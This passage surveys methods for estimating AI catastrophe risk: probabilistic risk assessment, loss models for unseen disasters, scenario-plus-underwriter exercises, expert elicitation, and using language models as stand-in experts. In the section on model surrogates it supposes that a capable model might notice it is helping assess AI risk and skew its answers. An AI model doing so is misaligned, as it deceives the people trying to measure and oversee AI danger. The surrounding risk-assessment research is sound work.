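Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of rare accidents. They divide an accident into failures of pumps, valves and people, estimate how often each occurs, and combine the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this method is hard to apply to AI. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and it might fail in ways its designers never considered.

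The assessment starts with a list of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forward from this list to possible harms, and backward from the harms to what would make them possible. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a broad band, write down their assumptions, and use a workbook to combine the results into a report card. This systematic search should depend less on which dangers come easily to mind. Broad bands also avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows quickly when the probabilities of several stages are multiplied. If each of four probabilities could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, their product could vary by a factor of 10,000.

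Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more concerned about dangers that nobody has thought of. They describe total losses over a period t as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters and each Z is the cost of one. An analyst who relies only on history has no costs to enter for a type of disaster that has never happened. Suppose one type has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $5 trillion, an average of $50 billion a year. There is an 82% chance that a 20-year record contains no such disaster, and the analyst would then put the cost at zero. An analyst whose record happened to contain one would put it at $250 billion a year, five times too high.

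One proposed remedy is to have one team write detailed disaster scenarios while an independent team of insurance underwriters estimates the probabilities and losses, and to do this repeatedly. The United States already does something like this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a street corner in Atlanta. In a mathematical model, this process gives better estimates than history alone, under reasonable assumptions about its costs. Its proponents add that it could also calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give implausible stories a low probability.

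If the teams are separate, the people setting the probabilities have no stake in the story. But its vividness can still sway them, and Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to be rich in detail. Added detail could raise a probability that it should lower, as in the Istanbul forecasts about Poland. To estimate damage, insurers need details such as which buildings are near the bomb. But the probability should cover all attacks of that kind, because the chance of one at that exact corner and time is close to zero.

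### Finding experts to ask

All of these methods need someone to supply the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop at which 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modeling discussed this problem. Good estimates of AI misuse require people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and very few do. The participants did not know whether superforecasters could replace such experts on these technical questions. AI benchmarks are of limited help because they measure what a model can do, not how often people would use it to cause harm. The participants also thought that many current risk models give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small share of the possible scenarios.

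Some researchers have asked language models to stand in for human experts, which is much cheaper. In some studies, the models' estimates closely matched the experts'. But different models can give inconsistent answers, and they do better on subjects that are common in their training data. Even a close match doesn't prove accuracy when the experts disagree among themselves. The method is also circular because the models are the same kind of system whose danger the analysts want to measure. A more capable model might detect that it is helping to assess AI risk and skew its answers. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining language models with human experts instead of ruling out the models.

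Some researchers also suggest testing models of AI risk one step at a time. For example, a randomized trial could measure how many more novice hackers complete an attack with access to an AI model than without it, and the result could be compared with the experts' prediction for that step. The same approach could test some early stages of a catastrophe scenario, but no experiment can safely test whether humanity would recover after losing control.
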